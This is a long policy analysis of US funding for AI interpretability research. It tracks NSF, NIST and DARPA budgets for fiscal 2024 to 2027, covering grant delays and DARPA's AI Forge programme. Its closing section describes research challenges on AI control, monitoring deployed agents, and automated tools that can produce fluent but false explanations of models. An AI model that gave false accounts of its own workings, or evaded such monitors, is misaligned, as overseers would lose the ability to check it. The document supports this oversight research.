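| Directorate or office | AI, fiscal 2024 ($ millions) | AI, request ($ millions) | Change in AI | Change in whole budget |
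|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 342.2 | 284.5 | −16.8% | −65.0% |
| Engineering | 77.8 | 83.2 | +6.9% | −75.0% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.1 | 90.1 | +23.3% | −66.8% |
| Technology and partnerships | 72.2 | 72.2 | 0 | −43.4% |
| Education | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0 | −75.0% |
| Biology | 20.0 | 50.0 | +150% | −71.5% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 12.4 | 15.0 | +20.8% | −67.6% |
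| Geosciences, including polar research | 2.0 | 24.2 | about twelvefold | −44.6% |
| Cross-agency activities | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −58.7% |
| NSF total | 635.7 | 655.2 | +3.1% | −56.9% |

The request would have cut AI money for computer science by $57.6 million and given the other directorates $77.2 million more. Computer science's share of NSF's AI spending would have dropped from 54% to 43%. The largest gains would have gone to biology and the geosciences, where researchers mostly use AI as a tool for studying something else.

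NSF's AI figure is the total of what its directorates spend on the subject, not a separate account, and NSF warns that it may overlap with the totals for other topics. Some of the figures are hard to believe if AI means only AI research. In the computer science directorate, AI would have grown from 35% of the budget to 82%, leaving $62 million for all other computing research, such as networks, databases and the theory of algorithms, a tenth of what it had in 2024.

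NSF could have come close to that by funding almost nothing but AI, or by counting more of its work as AI. There is some evidence that it counted broadly. The directorate planned to spend $96.2 million on research infrastructure, such as supercomputers for scientists. Adding that to its $284.5 million for AI gives $380.7 million, which is $34.5 million more than its whole budget, so at least $34.5 million must be counted under both headings. Computing facilities can be useful to interpretability researchers, but no research group would have received this part of the AI total as a grant.

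### Would the line have shielded interpretability?

The request was this administration's first budget that could be used to test how a funding cut and a research priority combine. The dispute over it was about AI research in general, and either side could use interpretability to support its case.

The administration argues that a shrinking agency should concentrate on what matters most, and the budget figures partly support this. Lewis-Burke, a consultancy that advises universities on federal funding, judged that the request would generally spare AI and quantum research from major cuts. The AI research NSF says it would support includes the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making", which covers much of what interpretability researchers do. NSF also counts interpretability grants from its general computer science programmes toward its AI total, so it could not have cut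 many of them without missing its own target. The field is also small, and one per cent of the AI line, $6.6 million, would pay for a dozen or so university grants of half a million dollars each.

The weakness is that NSF promised a total for AI but no amounts for individual subjects. Explainability is listed alongside about a dozen other subjects, including robotics, computer vision and chip design. In the chapter on the research account, NSF named machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing as the foundations it would advance, but not explainability. It could have met the AI target entirely with projects that apply AI to proteins and weather. AI funding was also due to fall by a sixth in the directorate most likely to fund interpretability.

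Critics of the cuts stress that AI research depends on much that is not itself AI research, and for general grants they have some good evidence. NSF expected to spend $280 million on 400 to 600 awards through Future Computing Research, its main competition for computer science proposals. The request left the whole Computer and Information Science and Engineering directorate, which runs the competition, about $250 million for the year, excluding infrastructure. Even if the directorate had funded nothing else, a single year's money would not have covered the competition at its planned size. NSF might have spread the awards over several years, or held a smaller competition in which AI proposals did comparatively well.

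The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories, argued before the request that such losses would be hard to replace. Its *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing* credits NSF with nearly 80% of fundamental computing research at US universities. CRA represents recipients of NSF funding, and the figure depends on what counts as fundamental, but the Congressional Research Service also lists computer science among the fields where NSF is a major source of university funding. A department that lost NSF support would have few other federal sources of funding.

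NSF listed a "strategically prepared" research workforce among its aims, but its request would have cut support for graduate training. It proposed reducing its Graduate Research Fellowships, which pay students directly, from $285 million to $127 million. It requested no money for its research traineeships, which had received $58 million. AERA noted that the request would also end the CAREER programme for young faculty, who would supervise those students.

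There are two replies to the argument about training. First, research grants also pay graduate students, so the AI line would have supported some of them. Second, NSF estimates that it supports only about 4% of US science and engineering graduate students. That share varies widely between fields, though, and computer science departments rely on NSF more than most. Several companies also train interpretability researchers, but they generally recruit people who already have a doctorate or have worked in a university group.

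The critics' third concern was cuts to neighbouring disciplines. NSF wrote that its AI investments would bring together mathematics, linguistics, cognitive science, psychology and philosophy, among other fields, but it proposed to cut its mathematics division by 75%, from $227 million to $57 million, and its division for behavioural and cognitive sciences by 77%. Interpretability borrows from both fields. The techniques for finding patterns in a model's activations are largely applied linear algebra and statistics, and several of its experiments copy how neuroscientists alter brain activity and observe what changes. It is unclear how much a given interpretability project would suffer from having fewer mathematicians, and none of the critics offered an estimate. The concern is plausible over a decade, but it is the part of their case with the weakest evidence.

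The AI budget line would probably have protected existing interpretability grants better than almost any other computing research, but left them somewhat worse off than in 2024. AI money in the computer science directorate would have fallen by a sixth, which is a fair first guess at the loss for these grants, though a programme officer who took the Action Plan seriously could have reduced it. The effect on people would have come later and lasted longer, because a doctoral student who gets no fellowship in 2026 is missing from the field in 2031, even if AI funding is healthy by then. Training is also easy to overlook when budgets recover. In a joint letter published in January 2026 by CASC, a coalition of academic computing centres, computing societies thanked Congress for rejecting most of the cuts but noted that NSF's traineeships had still lost money (CASC, 2026).

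## What did Congress decide for fiscal 2026 and 2027?

For fiscal 2026, Congress rejected almost all of the White House's proposed cut to NSF. It gave the agency $8,750 million, 3.4% less than in fiscal 2025 and more than twice the request. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested nearly the same amount as it had for 2026, $3,963 million, but this time it did not keep NSF's funding for AI research level. Congress has not passed a full-year spending law for 2027, and the agencies are operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

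### How NSF kept its research money

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $9.0 billion for NSF on 17 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Six days later, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which made interpretability an official priority.

House appropriators proposed $7.0 billion, still $3.1 billion more than the president did. Zhang (2025) reported in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding* that senators of both parties supported nearly level science budgets, while the House figures advanced with only Republican support.

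The two chambers did not agree in time for the new fiscal year, and a 43-day shutdown followed. The law that ended it kept most agencies at their 2025 funding levels until 30 January 2026. Negotiators released a compromise covering three spending bills on 5 January, the House passed it on 8 January, and President Trump signed it on 23 January.

*Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), by COSSA, a lobbying group for the social sciences, lists the amounts at each stage. The table uses these amounts, with the 2025 education figure corrected so that the accounts add up.

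| NSF account ($ millions) | 2025 | Request | House | Senate | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7,177 | 3,276, with education | 6,373, with education | 7,177 | 7,177 |
| Education | 1,172 | – | – | 1,000 | 938 |
| Building large facilities | 234 | 251 | 251 | 350 | 251 |
| Running the agency | 448 | 355 | 355 | 444 | 355 |
| Total, with two small offices | 9,060 | 3,903 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,750 |

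In nominal terms, Congress kept the research account at its 2025 level, as House Appropriations Committee Democrats say. COSSA reports a 14% cut to research only because its 2025 figure includes the education money.

NSF's $310 million cut came from outside its research budget. Education lost $234 million and the agency's running costs $93 million, while the account for large facilities gained $17 million. Congress cut running costs by 21%, exactly as the White House had asked. That account pays for the staff who review proposals and sign grants, so NSF had a fifth less money to administer the same research budget.

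Negotiators also limited how NSF could divide the research money. COSSA quotes their instruction that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its fiscal 2024 level. The computer science directorate had $989 million that year, so under the instruction it should get at least about $940 million, compared with the $346 million the White House had proposed. The instruction is in the explanatory statement, not the law.

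The floor protects the directorate most likely to fund interpretability, but it also protects every other directorate, which leaves NSF little room to pay for a new priority by taking money from biology or geosciences. NSF could move roughly $360 million at most between directorates, about five per cent of the whole research account. A programme officer in computer science who wants more money for interpretability would mostly have to take it from other computer science research.

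The earlier House report directs NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing. Instructions in the House and Senate reports still apply unless the final agreement overrides them. But the only AI funding COSSA lists for NSF is $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing. That could help university groups that study open models, though they would compete with other researchers for access.

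### NIST's two totals

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion including earmarks, which are sums reserved for named projects, often buildings or equipment at universities in members' home states. Without earmarks, NIST received $1.18 billion, 2.3% more than in 2025. AIP's *The Week of Jan 5, 2026* (2026) puts the earmarks in NIST's budget at roughly $660 million, all for projects outside the agency.

The law's official total for NIST is the larger figure, $1.85 billion, which is misleading because it includes earmarks. It is 60% above the previous year's $1,157 million, but that increase did not go to NIST's own scientists. Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on federal spending, reports $1.2 billion for the scientific and technical research account, which pays for NIST's laboratories and stood at $857 million a year earlier. Most of that rise is presumably earmarks too, since NIST's total without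 earmarks grew by less than $30 million. Any money for CAISI has to come out of the total without earmarks.

Still, Congress gave NIST a small increase, whereas the White House had proposed cutting its budget by 28%, to $832 million.

### The defence bill

DARPA's money came in a separate law, which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 after funding for the Pentagon and several other departments had lapsed for a few days. The law provides $148.6 billion for military research, development and testing, 3% more than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

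Most of that total pays for developing and testing weapons. The more scientific part, which runs from basic research to advanced technology development, received $21.3 billion in 2025, about 15% of the whole. The White House had asked to cut this part by 10%, and applied research within it by 20%. The Congressional Research Service breaks down the request this way but gives the enacted sums only by account, so funding for the kind of work that DARPA pays for could have risen or fallen within the 3% increase.

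DARPA shares its account with the Missile Defense Agency, the defence secretary's office, 15 other organisations and some classified work. Congress gave the account $35.249 billion, only $10 million more than in 2025. The House had wanted $36.5 billion, the Senate committee $33.1 billion and the White House $33.9 billion. DARPA's own budget could still change, because moving one per cent of the account to missile defence would take about $350 million from the other organisations.

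During the autumn shutdown, the administration used unspent 2025 Pentagon money to pay soldiers, including a reported $8.0 billion from research and development. The Congressional Research Service could not establish which accounts lost money or whether the Pentagon would restore it.

Congress had already added defence money through a budget law of 4 July 2025, including $250 million "for the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The phrase would cover almost any work on AI, and the Congressional Research Service names no recipient. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to spend the money but told Congress that it planned to use all of it in fiscal 2026.

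### The second request

NSF sent Congress its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) on 3 April 2026, less than three months after Congress rejected the previous request. The new request was $60 million higher than the previous one, but 54.7% below what Congress had just given the agency. The White House again proposed to merge education into the research account. It also proposed to abolish the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Combined funding for research and education would have fallen 58%, from $8,115 million to $3,410 million.

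In the first request, NSF sought $655 million for AI, slightly more than the $636 million it counted as AI spending in 2024, while proposing to cut almost everything else. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that the second request, made a year later, would cut NSF's AI research by 32% from its 2025 level. If the 2025 figure was similar to 2024's, the cut would leave about $430 million.

AI could still fairly be called a priority within NSF. The request lists it first, as a "Frontier Initiative" ahead of quantum information science, and would have cut its funding by 32%, compared with 55% for the agency as a whole. On the same assumption about 2025, AI's share of the budget would have risen from about 7% to about 11%. But researchers would have been applying for grants from a total about a third smaller.

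This weakens the best argument that the first request would have spared interpretability, which depended on NSF having an AI target to meet. With a lower total, NSF could drop a third of its AI work and still meet its own plan.

Vought and Kratsios's September 2025 memo, which covered fiscal 2027, named interpretability among the emphases of fundamental AI research. Yet in its fiscal 2027 request, the first prepared after that memo, the White House sought less money for the part of NSF's budget that funds interpretability grants. Many agency proposals were probably in draft before the memo arrived, and the administration may have meant the Pentagon to do the work. The cut to AI research at NSF may also have been deliberate. In their next memo, of July 2026, Kratsios and Vought warned against funding AI subfields where private capital was already abundant, and OMB may already have held that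 view in the spring. The published documents do not settle which explanation is true.

### Two committees with different totals

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, 20% less than in 2026. The House proposed the same amount a year earlier but accepted $8.75 billion in the final compromise, so the figure looks more like an opening position in negotiations than a forecast of final funding.

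COSSA calculates a 10.3% cut to research, but it again compares a merged research and education account with research alone. Counting education in both years, the House would cut the combined total by 20.6%.

The House did not need to cut NSF this deeply to stay within its own limit. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, a summary by the majority, gives a total of $77.3 billion for all the agencies in the bill, $670 million less than in 2026. NSF alone would lose $1.75 billion, so more than $1 billion of its loss would pay for other things in the same bill. The majority's stated aims include fighting fentanyl, supporting local police and countering China. Only part of the NSF cut would lower total spending, though some members call it a choice between science and debt.

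The House committee again told NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing, and encouraged it to support research on AI's implications for society. The passages COSSA quotes don't specify funding amounts. COSSA also sees in them a push from basic science towards commercial use, which would not help the slow kind of interpretability research that companies have been moving away from.

The Senate Appropriations Committee hoped to start on its bills in June 2026 but did not publish this draft until 12 November. The accompanying summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) calls the NSF change a modest increase. It is about half a per cent and would leave the agency's budget 3% below its 2024 level, before adjusting for inflation.

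The Senate sum for NIST looks like a small cut from $1.18 billion, although it is unclear from the summary whether that sum includes earmarks. If it does, NIST's own share is even smaller. The House would give NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

The Senate could give NSF more than the House because its bill is larger overall, at $81.1 billion, or $3.7 billion more than the House's. The Senate bill keeps NSF funding level and adds about $450 million for the Census Bureau, which is preparing the 2030 census. The two chambers therefore have to agree on the size of the whole bill before they can settle NSF's budget.

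The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens by listing AI, quantum science and weather research among the strategic fields that NSF and NIST funding supports. The bill is a committee print "in preparation for markup", meaning the committee published it before voting on it.

Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that NSF has lost its standing in the executive branch over twenty years while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending" it. Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF, but the votes of the past two years mostly support this argument. However, the House has twice proposed cutting NSF by a fifth or more, and the Senate has only kept the budget roughly flat while prices rise. Nobody on either committee has proposed an increase large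 enough to fund a new field of research without taking money from an old one.

### The stopgap and the December deadline

Congress avoided a shutdown at the start of fiscal 2027 by passing a continuing resolution unusually early. The Senate approved it in early August by 90 votes to 6, and the House cleared it on 1 September by 370 to 48 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). Both parties wanted to avoid a funding lapse just before the November midterm elections.

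The stopgap funds NSF at about the 2026 rate, which comes to roughly $1.7 billion for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. Any interpretability programme at NSF or NIST that was not under way by September normally has to wait for a full-year law.

Senators also used the stopgap to hold up a proposed OMB rule that would give political appointees more power over the approval of grants. House conservatives objected, and Democrats counted the delay as a victory. White House priorities currently influence NSF grants through programme officers' judgement. If appointees made the decisions, those priorities would count for more, and interpretability has already dropped off the White House's latest list for science budgets. The hold expires with the stopgap unless Congress renews it.

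By 30 November neither chamber had finished the twelve spending bills. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that nobody was talking about completing them and that another continuing resolution, until February or March, was likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that the administration has suggested 31 March as the end date, while some Democrats prefer February. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, opposes forcing a shutdown. But four senators said in November that they would not accept an extension without limits on spending for the war with Iran, so a lapse in funding remains possible. It would be the third of 2026, although the first two did not affect NSF and NIST because their full-year law was already in force.

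An extension into February or March would leave the decision to the Congress elected in November. The House bill and the Senate draft would expire when the old Congress ends in January. Appropriators usually reuse such texts, but the new Congress could start again from different totals.

The table gives each agency's sums in millions of dollars. A dash means that none of the sources named above gives a figure.

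| Agency and fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2026 | 3,903 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 8,750 |
| NSF, 2027 | 3,963 | 7,000 | 8,800 (draft) | Stopgap to 11 December 2026 |
| NIST, 2026 | 832 | – | – | 1,180 (1,850 with earmarks) |
| NIST, 2027 | – | about 1,000 | 1,100 (draft) | Stopgap to 11 December 2026 |

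## Did the money Congress restored reach researchers?

Only part of the money had reached researchers by the autumn of 2026. By 17 September, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, NSF had made 6,200 grants and committed $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 grants and $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). The amount committed was down 22%, although Congress had cut NSF's budget by only 3.4%. NSF can still commit the rest until September 2027.

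### Two lean years

NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 and 24% below the 2021–2024 average of 11,380. AAU, an association of research universities, took these figures from Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks federal grants. NSF's own count is lower because it covers only competitive awards, but it fell by nearly the same proportion, from 9,600 in 2024 to 7,400 in 2025. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports the 2025 figure.

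NSF spent its 2025 budget, but on fewer grants. Briefly's *Science*, a digest of an analysis in the journal *Science*, gives NSF's commitments that year as about $8.17 billion, much the same as in 2024. In its April 2026 budget appendix, the White House (2026) recorded only $48 million left over in NSF's research account, out of about $7.5 billion available.

Grants were also slow to go out in fiscal 2026. By mid-April NSF had made 613 grants, about a fifth of the usual number, and awarded about a third of the usual funding (APS News, *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts*, 2026). In mid-June Grant Witness (2026) calculated that NSF had spent 20% of its budget. The pace then picked up sharply, and by 19 August NSF had made 5,684 new awards. *Nature* expected a final count of about 6,100, according to a Chinese summary of its report (文, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, 2026).

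The 2026 totals probably ended close to the mid-September figures. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that NSF had effectively finished making grants, and in 2025 the count rose only from 8,600 to about 8,650 after mid-September. If 2026 went the same way, NSF committed roughly $1.8 billion less than in 2025. Its research and education appropriations fell by only $234 million, so most of the gap would be money that Congress provided and NSF did not use.

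NSF made 2,400 fewer new grants in 2026 than in 2025. About three-quarters of that drop reflects money that stayed at NSF, and a quarter reflects larger sums per grant. NSF committed about $1.02 million for each new grant in 2026, against $0.94 million in 2025. At the 2026 rate, the previous year's $8.1 billion would have corresponded to about 8,000 new grants. The split is only approximate because the totals include payments on older grants.

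### Cancelled grants

The administration cancelled more than 1,600 NSF grants worth over $1 billion in 2025. Groups representing thousands of scientists sued, but a judge declined to halt the cuts while the case continued, The Guardian (2025) reported. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated some of the terminations, and the White House flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

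The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimated that in 2025 the administration cut or froze over $3 billion in grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. About $1.4 billion of that was still frozen or cancelled at the start of 2026. AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026) reported that an appeals court had affirmed that agencies cannot carry out mass freezes of grants they have already issued.

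Cancellations mainly hurt researchers who already had grants. They explain little of the fall in new grants, since cancelling one grant can free money for others. The disruption did cause some delay. Grant Witness found that NSF made no awards for five working days in April 2025, during the terminations.

### Late money, late plans and fewer staff

Fiscal 2026 began with a government shutdown, and NSF made no awards between 24 September and 18 November 2025. That gap of 38 working days is the longest on Grant Witness's list, which goes back to 1970. In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), NSF spokesman Michael England attributed the timing of awards to the funding lapse. The lapse can explain the autumn delay, but NSF had still made only 613 grants almost three months after President Trump signed the full-year funding law on 23 January.

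By then the delay was inside the executive branch. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026) reports that some NSF units learned their 2026 budgets only in mid-June, five months after the law passed. Programme managers hesitate to recommend grants before they know how much they can spend. NIST also had to wait, with its spend plan still under executive branch review on 27 March, two months after the law passed, according to the timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

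The administration had also reduced NSF's staff, and Congress cut the account that pays them by a fifth. NSF replaced its 37 research divisions with sections and took visiting university scientists out of supervisory jobs, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. There seems to be no estimate of how many fewer grants NSF awarded as a result. Staffing is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because NSF also held back proposals that its reviewers had already approved. One internal memo instructed programme officers to withdraw recommendations already in the queue and not to tell the applicants.

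### Paying for several years at once

NSF used to pay for many grants in yearly instalments. Staff now say they are no longer allowed to do this in most cases, according to 文's summary of the *Nature* report. NSF instead pays for new grants in full at the start, and has been paying off the remaining years of older grants all at once. This reduces the number of new grants even when the budget stays the same.

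Suppose an agency has $100 million a year, and each grant costs $1 million over five years. If it pays each grant $200,000 a year, it can start 100 grants every year, spending $80 million on the 400 grants from the previous four years and $20 million on the first instalments of the new ones. If it then switches to paying for new grants in full up front, it still owes $80 million that year on the older grants, so the remaining $20 million funds 20 new grants instead of 100.

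| Year | Due on older grants ($ millions) | Left for new grants ($ millions) | New grants | Grants under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 420 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 320 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The agency is back to 100 new grants in the fifth year, but only 300 projects are under way by then, and the number doesn't return to 500 until the ninth year. Paying off older grants early leaves even less money for new ones at the start. In this example the agency owes $200 million on existing grants, so paying them all off at once would take two years' budget and leave nothing for new applicants.

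Researchers whose grants are paid in full up front no longer depend on the next appropriation to fund their later years, which matters when the White House has twice asked to cut NSF by more than half. But full payment would also make such a cut easier to carry out, because NSF would owe fewer instalments.

NIH obligated all its money in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 but made fewer awards each year, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges.

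### The money NSF held centrally

According to 文, new grants fell in 2026 mainly because NSF put $1 billion of its budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use. An NSF employee who asked not to be named said most of the money would go to a programme on major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Mervis's unnamed sources suspected it would go to the X-Labs instead. NSF announced the X-Labs in May 2026 and plans to give perhaps half a dozen of them up to $300 million each over six years to turn NSF's discoveries into products and industries. The two accounts may describe overlapping plans, and NSF has not explained where the money is going.

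The 2026 appropriation contained no money for X-Labs (Eos, 2026). NSF will pay for them through "other transactions", a type of contract outside the usual grant rules. Counts of grants may miss these contracts and so could somewhat understate the money that reached researchers by the end of the year.

Widder's figures show the same shift in NSF's spending plan. The research account is exactly as large in 2026 as in 2024, but the budget of the directorate for technology and partnerships, which runs the X-Labs, rose from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. Most of the lost money that didn't go to the technology directorate went to cross-agency activities, running costs and polar research.

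### Computer science, AI and interpretability

The published counts do not separate out computer science or AI grants. In April the slump was visible in every NSF directorate, according to APS News. The spending plan gives the computing directorate less than the roughly $940 million required by Congress's 5% limit on cuts. Its cut was probably smaller than most. Engineering, geosciences, biology and the social sciences lost between 17% and 40%, so computing and the physical sciences together must have lost less than the 16% average.

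AI also seems to have fared better than neighbouring subjects. The social sciences directorate had made only 84 new awards by August, about 11% of its average, mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, economics and political science received none. If the central account does pay for AI, some of the money that computing researchers lost could return to their field, though through a new programme with its own rules. An interpretability group applying for an ordinary grant would still have faced a smaller pool.

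Computing departments have started looking for money outside the federal government. Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, said he was increasingly seeking money from foundations and from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*). He also called some of the administration's AI funding promising, and his university benefits from the Genesis Mission. Companies that pay for research on self-driving cars will not necessarily pay for research on why language models behave as they do.

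Two other losses could affect interpretability later. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reported that new mathematics grants were more than 30% below recent years. Across all subjects, 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

There appears to be no public record of an interpretability project being cancelled or delayed. Outsiders would be able to find a cancelled grant, because NSF publishes its awards and Grant Witness tracks terminations, but they usually could not detect a delay because they cannot see which proposals are waiting for a decision.

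### What Congress wrote, and what NSF did

Congress tried to prevent much of this. The negotiators of the fiscal 2026 agreement capped the cut to any directorate at 5% of its 2024 level and told NSF to spread its research money equitably. Under that cap, NSF could have taken at most about $270 million from the six older directorates. It took $860 million, and all six lost more than 5%. The cap is not in the law itself, so NSF could disregard it without clearly breaking a statute.

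The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026) lists its main protections:

- It rejects the White House's plan to abolish the social sciences directorate.
- It criticises the administration for breaching the earlier limit on cuts to directorates.
- It requires NSF to publish funding opportunities on time.
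- It keeps the overhead rates that universities negotiated for 2024, which would make it hard for OMB to impose lower ones.

The Senate committee also added or strengthened requirements across its bills for agencies to report their spending plans. The House bill has few such protections and leaves more to NSF's discretion.

The foundation, an advocacy group, wants stronger oversight in the final bills. It mainly objects that the Senate neither repeals nor pauses OMB's proposed rule on grant approvals. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) noted that only the stopgap law is holding the rule back. Fixing overhead rates would limit one effect of the rule but leave the rest. Like the 5% limit, several of the Senate's NSF protections are weak because they are in the committee's report.

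The administration defends making fewer grants as a deliberate choice. NSF says that it now concentrates on longer and larger awards, which reduce paperwork for researchers, and that it is investing in basic research in line with the administration's priorities. A White House spokeswoman told Deng that the government would stop funding "politicized research" and direct money to the "best science". Larger awards can explain why NSF made fewer grants, as it did in 2025, but not why it also committed less money in 2026. NSF's spokesperson did not directly answer *Nature*'s question about the withheld funds.

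In August NSF announced 12 new funding competitions worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research. Peer review takes months, so few if any of those grants could have gone out before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. NSF may intend to use the competitions to spend its leftover 2026 money before the September 2027 deadline. Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that NSF has traditionally committed its money in the first year.

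## What has DARPA put behind interpretability?

DARPA has set up AI Forge, a programme it leads with NSF and runs in collaboration with CAISI. The programme has a published research agenda, a nonprofit manager and about 130 interested universities, but DARPA's announcements give no total budget. It funds university projects on interpretability and other subjects for up to a year, with a cap of $1.5 million each in the first round. By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan recommended a programme of this kind, DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards.

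### From a workshop to a first round

DARPA began with a workshop in January 2026 that brought together eight frontier AI companies (developers of the most advanced models), chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA, the participants agreed on the research problems that matter most for national security. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no universities, although universities will do the research.

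On 1 June DARPA and NSF published the resulting list of 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.

The same day, DARPA issued a request for information, which commits neither side to anything. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave each university three weeks to send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior official. DARPA asked universities to rank the three subjects by interest, and to say whether they could handle classified research and whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being chosen.

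Nearly 130 universities replied. DARPA took this as proof of urgent nationwide demand, but the number is weaker evidence than that because replying took little effort and committed the universities to nothing. The rankings would be more informative, since they would show how many put interpretability first, but DARPA said it would not make the responses public.

The next step was a forum of universities, companies and agencies, which the nonprofit Riverside Research administers. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the forum's software, describes how a round works. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to member universities, which reply with five-page abstracts. A Governing Council invites the teams with the best abstracts to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the teams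 have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the council. DARPA expects to open a new round about every six months.

The first call for proposals went out, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes that round as closed. In late summer the forum's page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals later promised a schedule for the next round on 23 October. No schedule, Pitch Day result or award seems to have become public since. Riverside Research notifies teams directly, and members see schedules through the forum's portal, so projects could have started without a public announcement.

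### How big is a project?

In June DARPA described projects of "$750K to $3M or higher" and expected "several" awards a year. The first round's cap was $1.5 million including overheads, half the $3 million figure. That amount might support a team of ten for a year. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

DARPA provides computing on top of the grant. Applicants had to estimate their computing needs but leave them out of the main budget, and there was no fixed ceiling for each project. A chart in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), a slide deck by the programme's manager at DARPA, Matthew Marge, shows projects receiving computing power, credits for frontier models and operational data alongside base funding. For interpretability, this support could be worth more than the grant, because the largest models are expensive to run and a university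 can't buy that access out of an ordinary research budget.

However, credits solve only part of the access problem. They normally let researchers send a model questions and collect its answers, which is enough to study its behaviour. Researchers who want to change a model's internals would need more access. The first round offered cloud services rather than models that researchers host themselves, so these groups would probably have to work on open models.

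### Five challenges for interpretability researchers

DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as making the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people. Its goal is "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that someone in a particular job can act on. Researchers have to show that their methods help by testing them on tasks that resemble real missions. Methods are eligible whether they look inside a model or study only its behaviour.

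"Scaling Causal Interpretability for Predictive Diagnostics" is the challenge closest to the Anthropic research described earlier. Many methods can show that an internal feature was active when a model gave an answer, but not that it caused the answer. Anthropic's researchers came closer to showing causation when they edited "rabbit" into "mouse" and the rhyme changed about half the time. A team taking up this challenge would run similar interventions on bigger models and harder tasks, use the results to predict how the models behave under stress, and check those predictions. DARPA also hopes the same tools could extract new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data.

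"Black-Box Analysis of Long-Horizon Failures for Verifiable Accountability" covers systems that the researcher cannot see inside. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, misreads a unit of measurement at step 12 and so orders the wrong spare parts at step 300. An investigator with only the log could replay the run many times, changing one early event each time, until a change prevents the mistake. DARPA considers current methods of this kind too short-range, so a team would have to extend them to long sequences. The team would also build tools that monitor systems in use and keep records reliable enough to settle who or what was at fault.

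Specialists now do much of the work of explaining models by hand. "Automated Interpretability at Scale" is about software that would do this work for them, covering images, sound and sensor data as well as text, and adapting each explanation to its reader. DARPA warns that such software could produce fluent but false explanations, like the white jacket that Anthropic's method invented. A team would therefore also have to build a way to check the explanations continuously. Checking is probably the harder part, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

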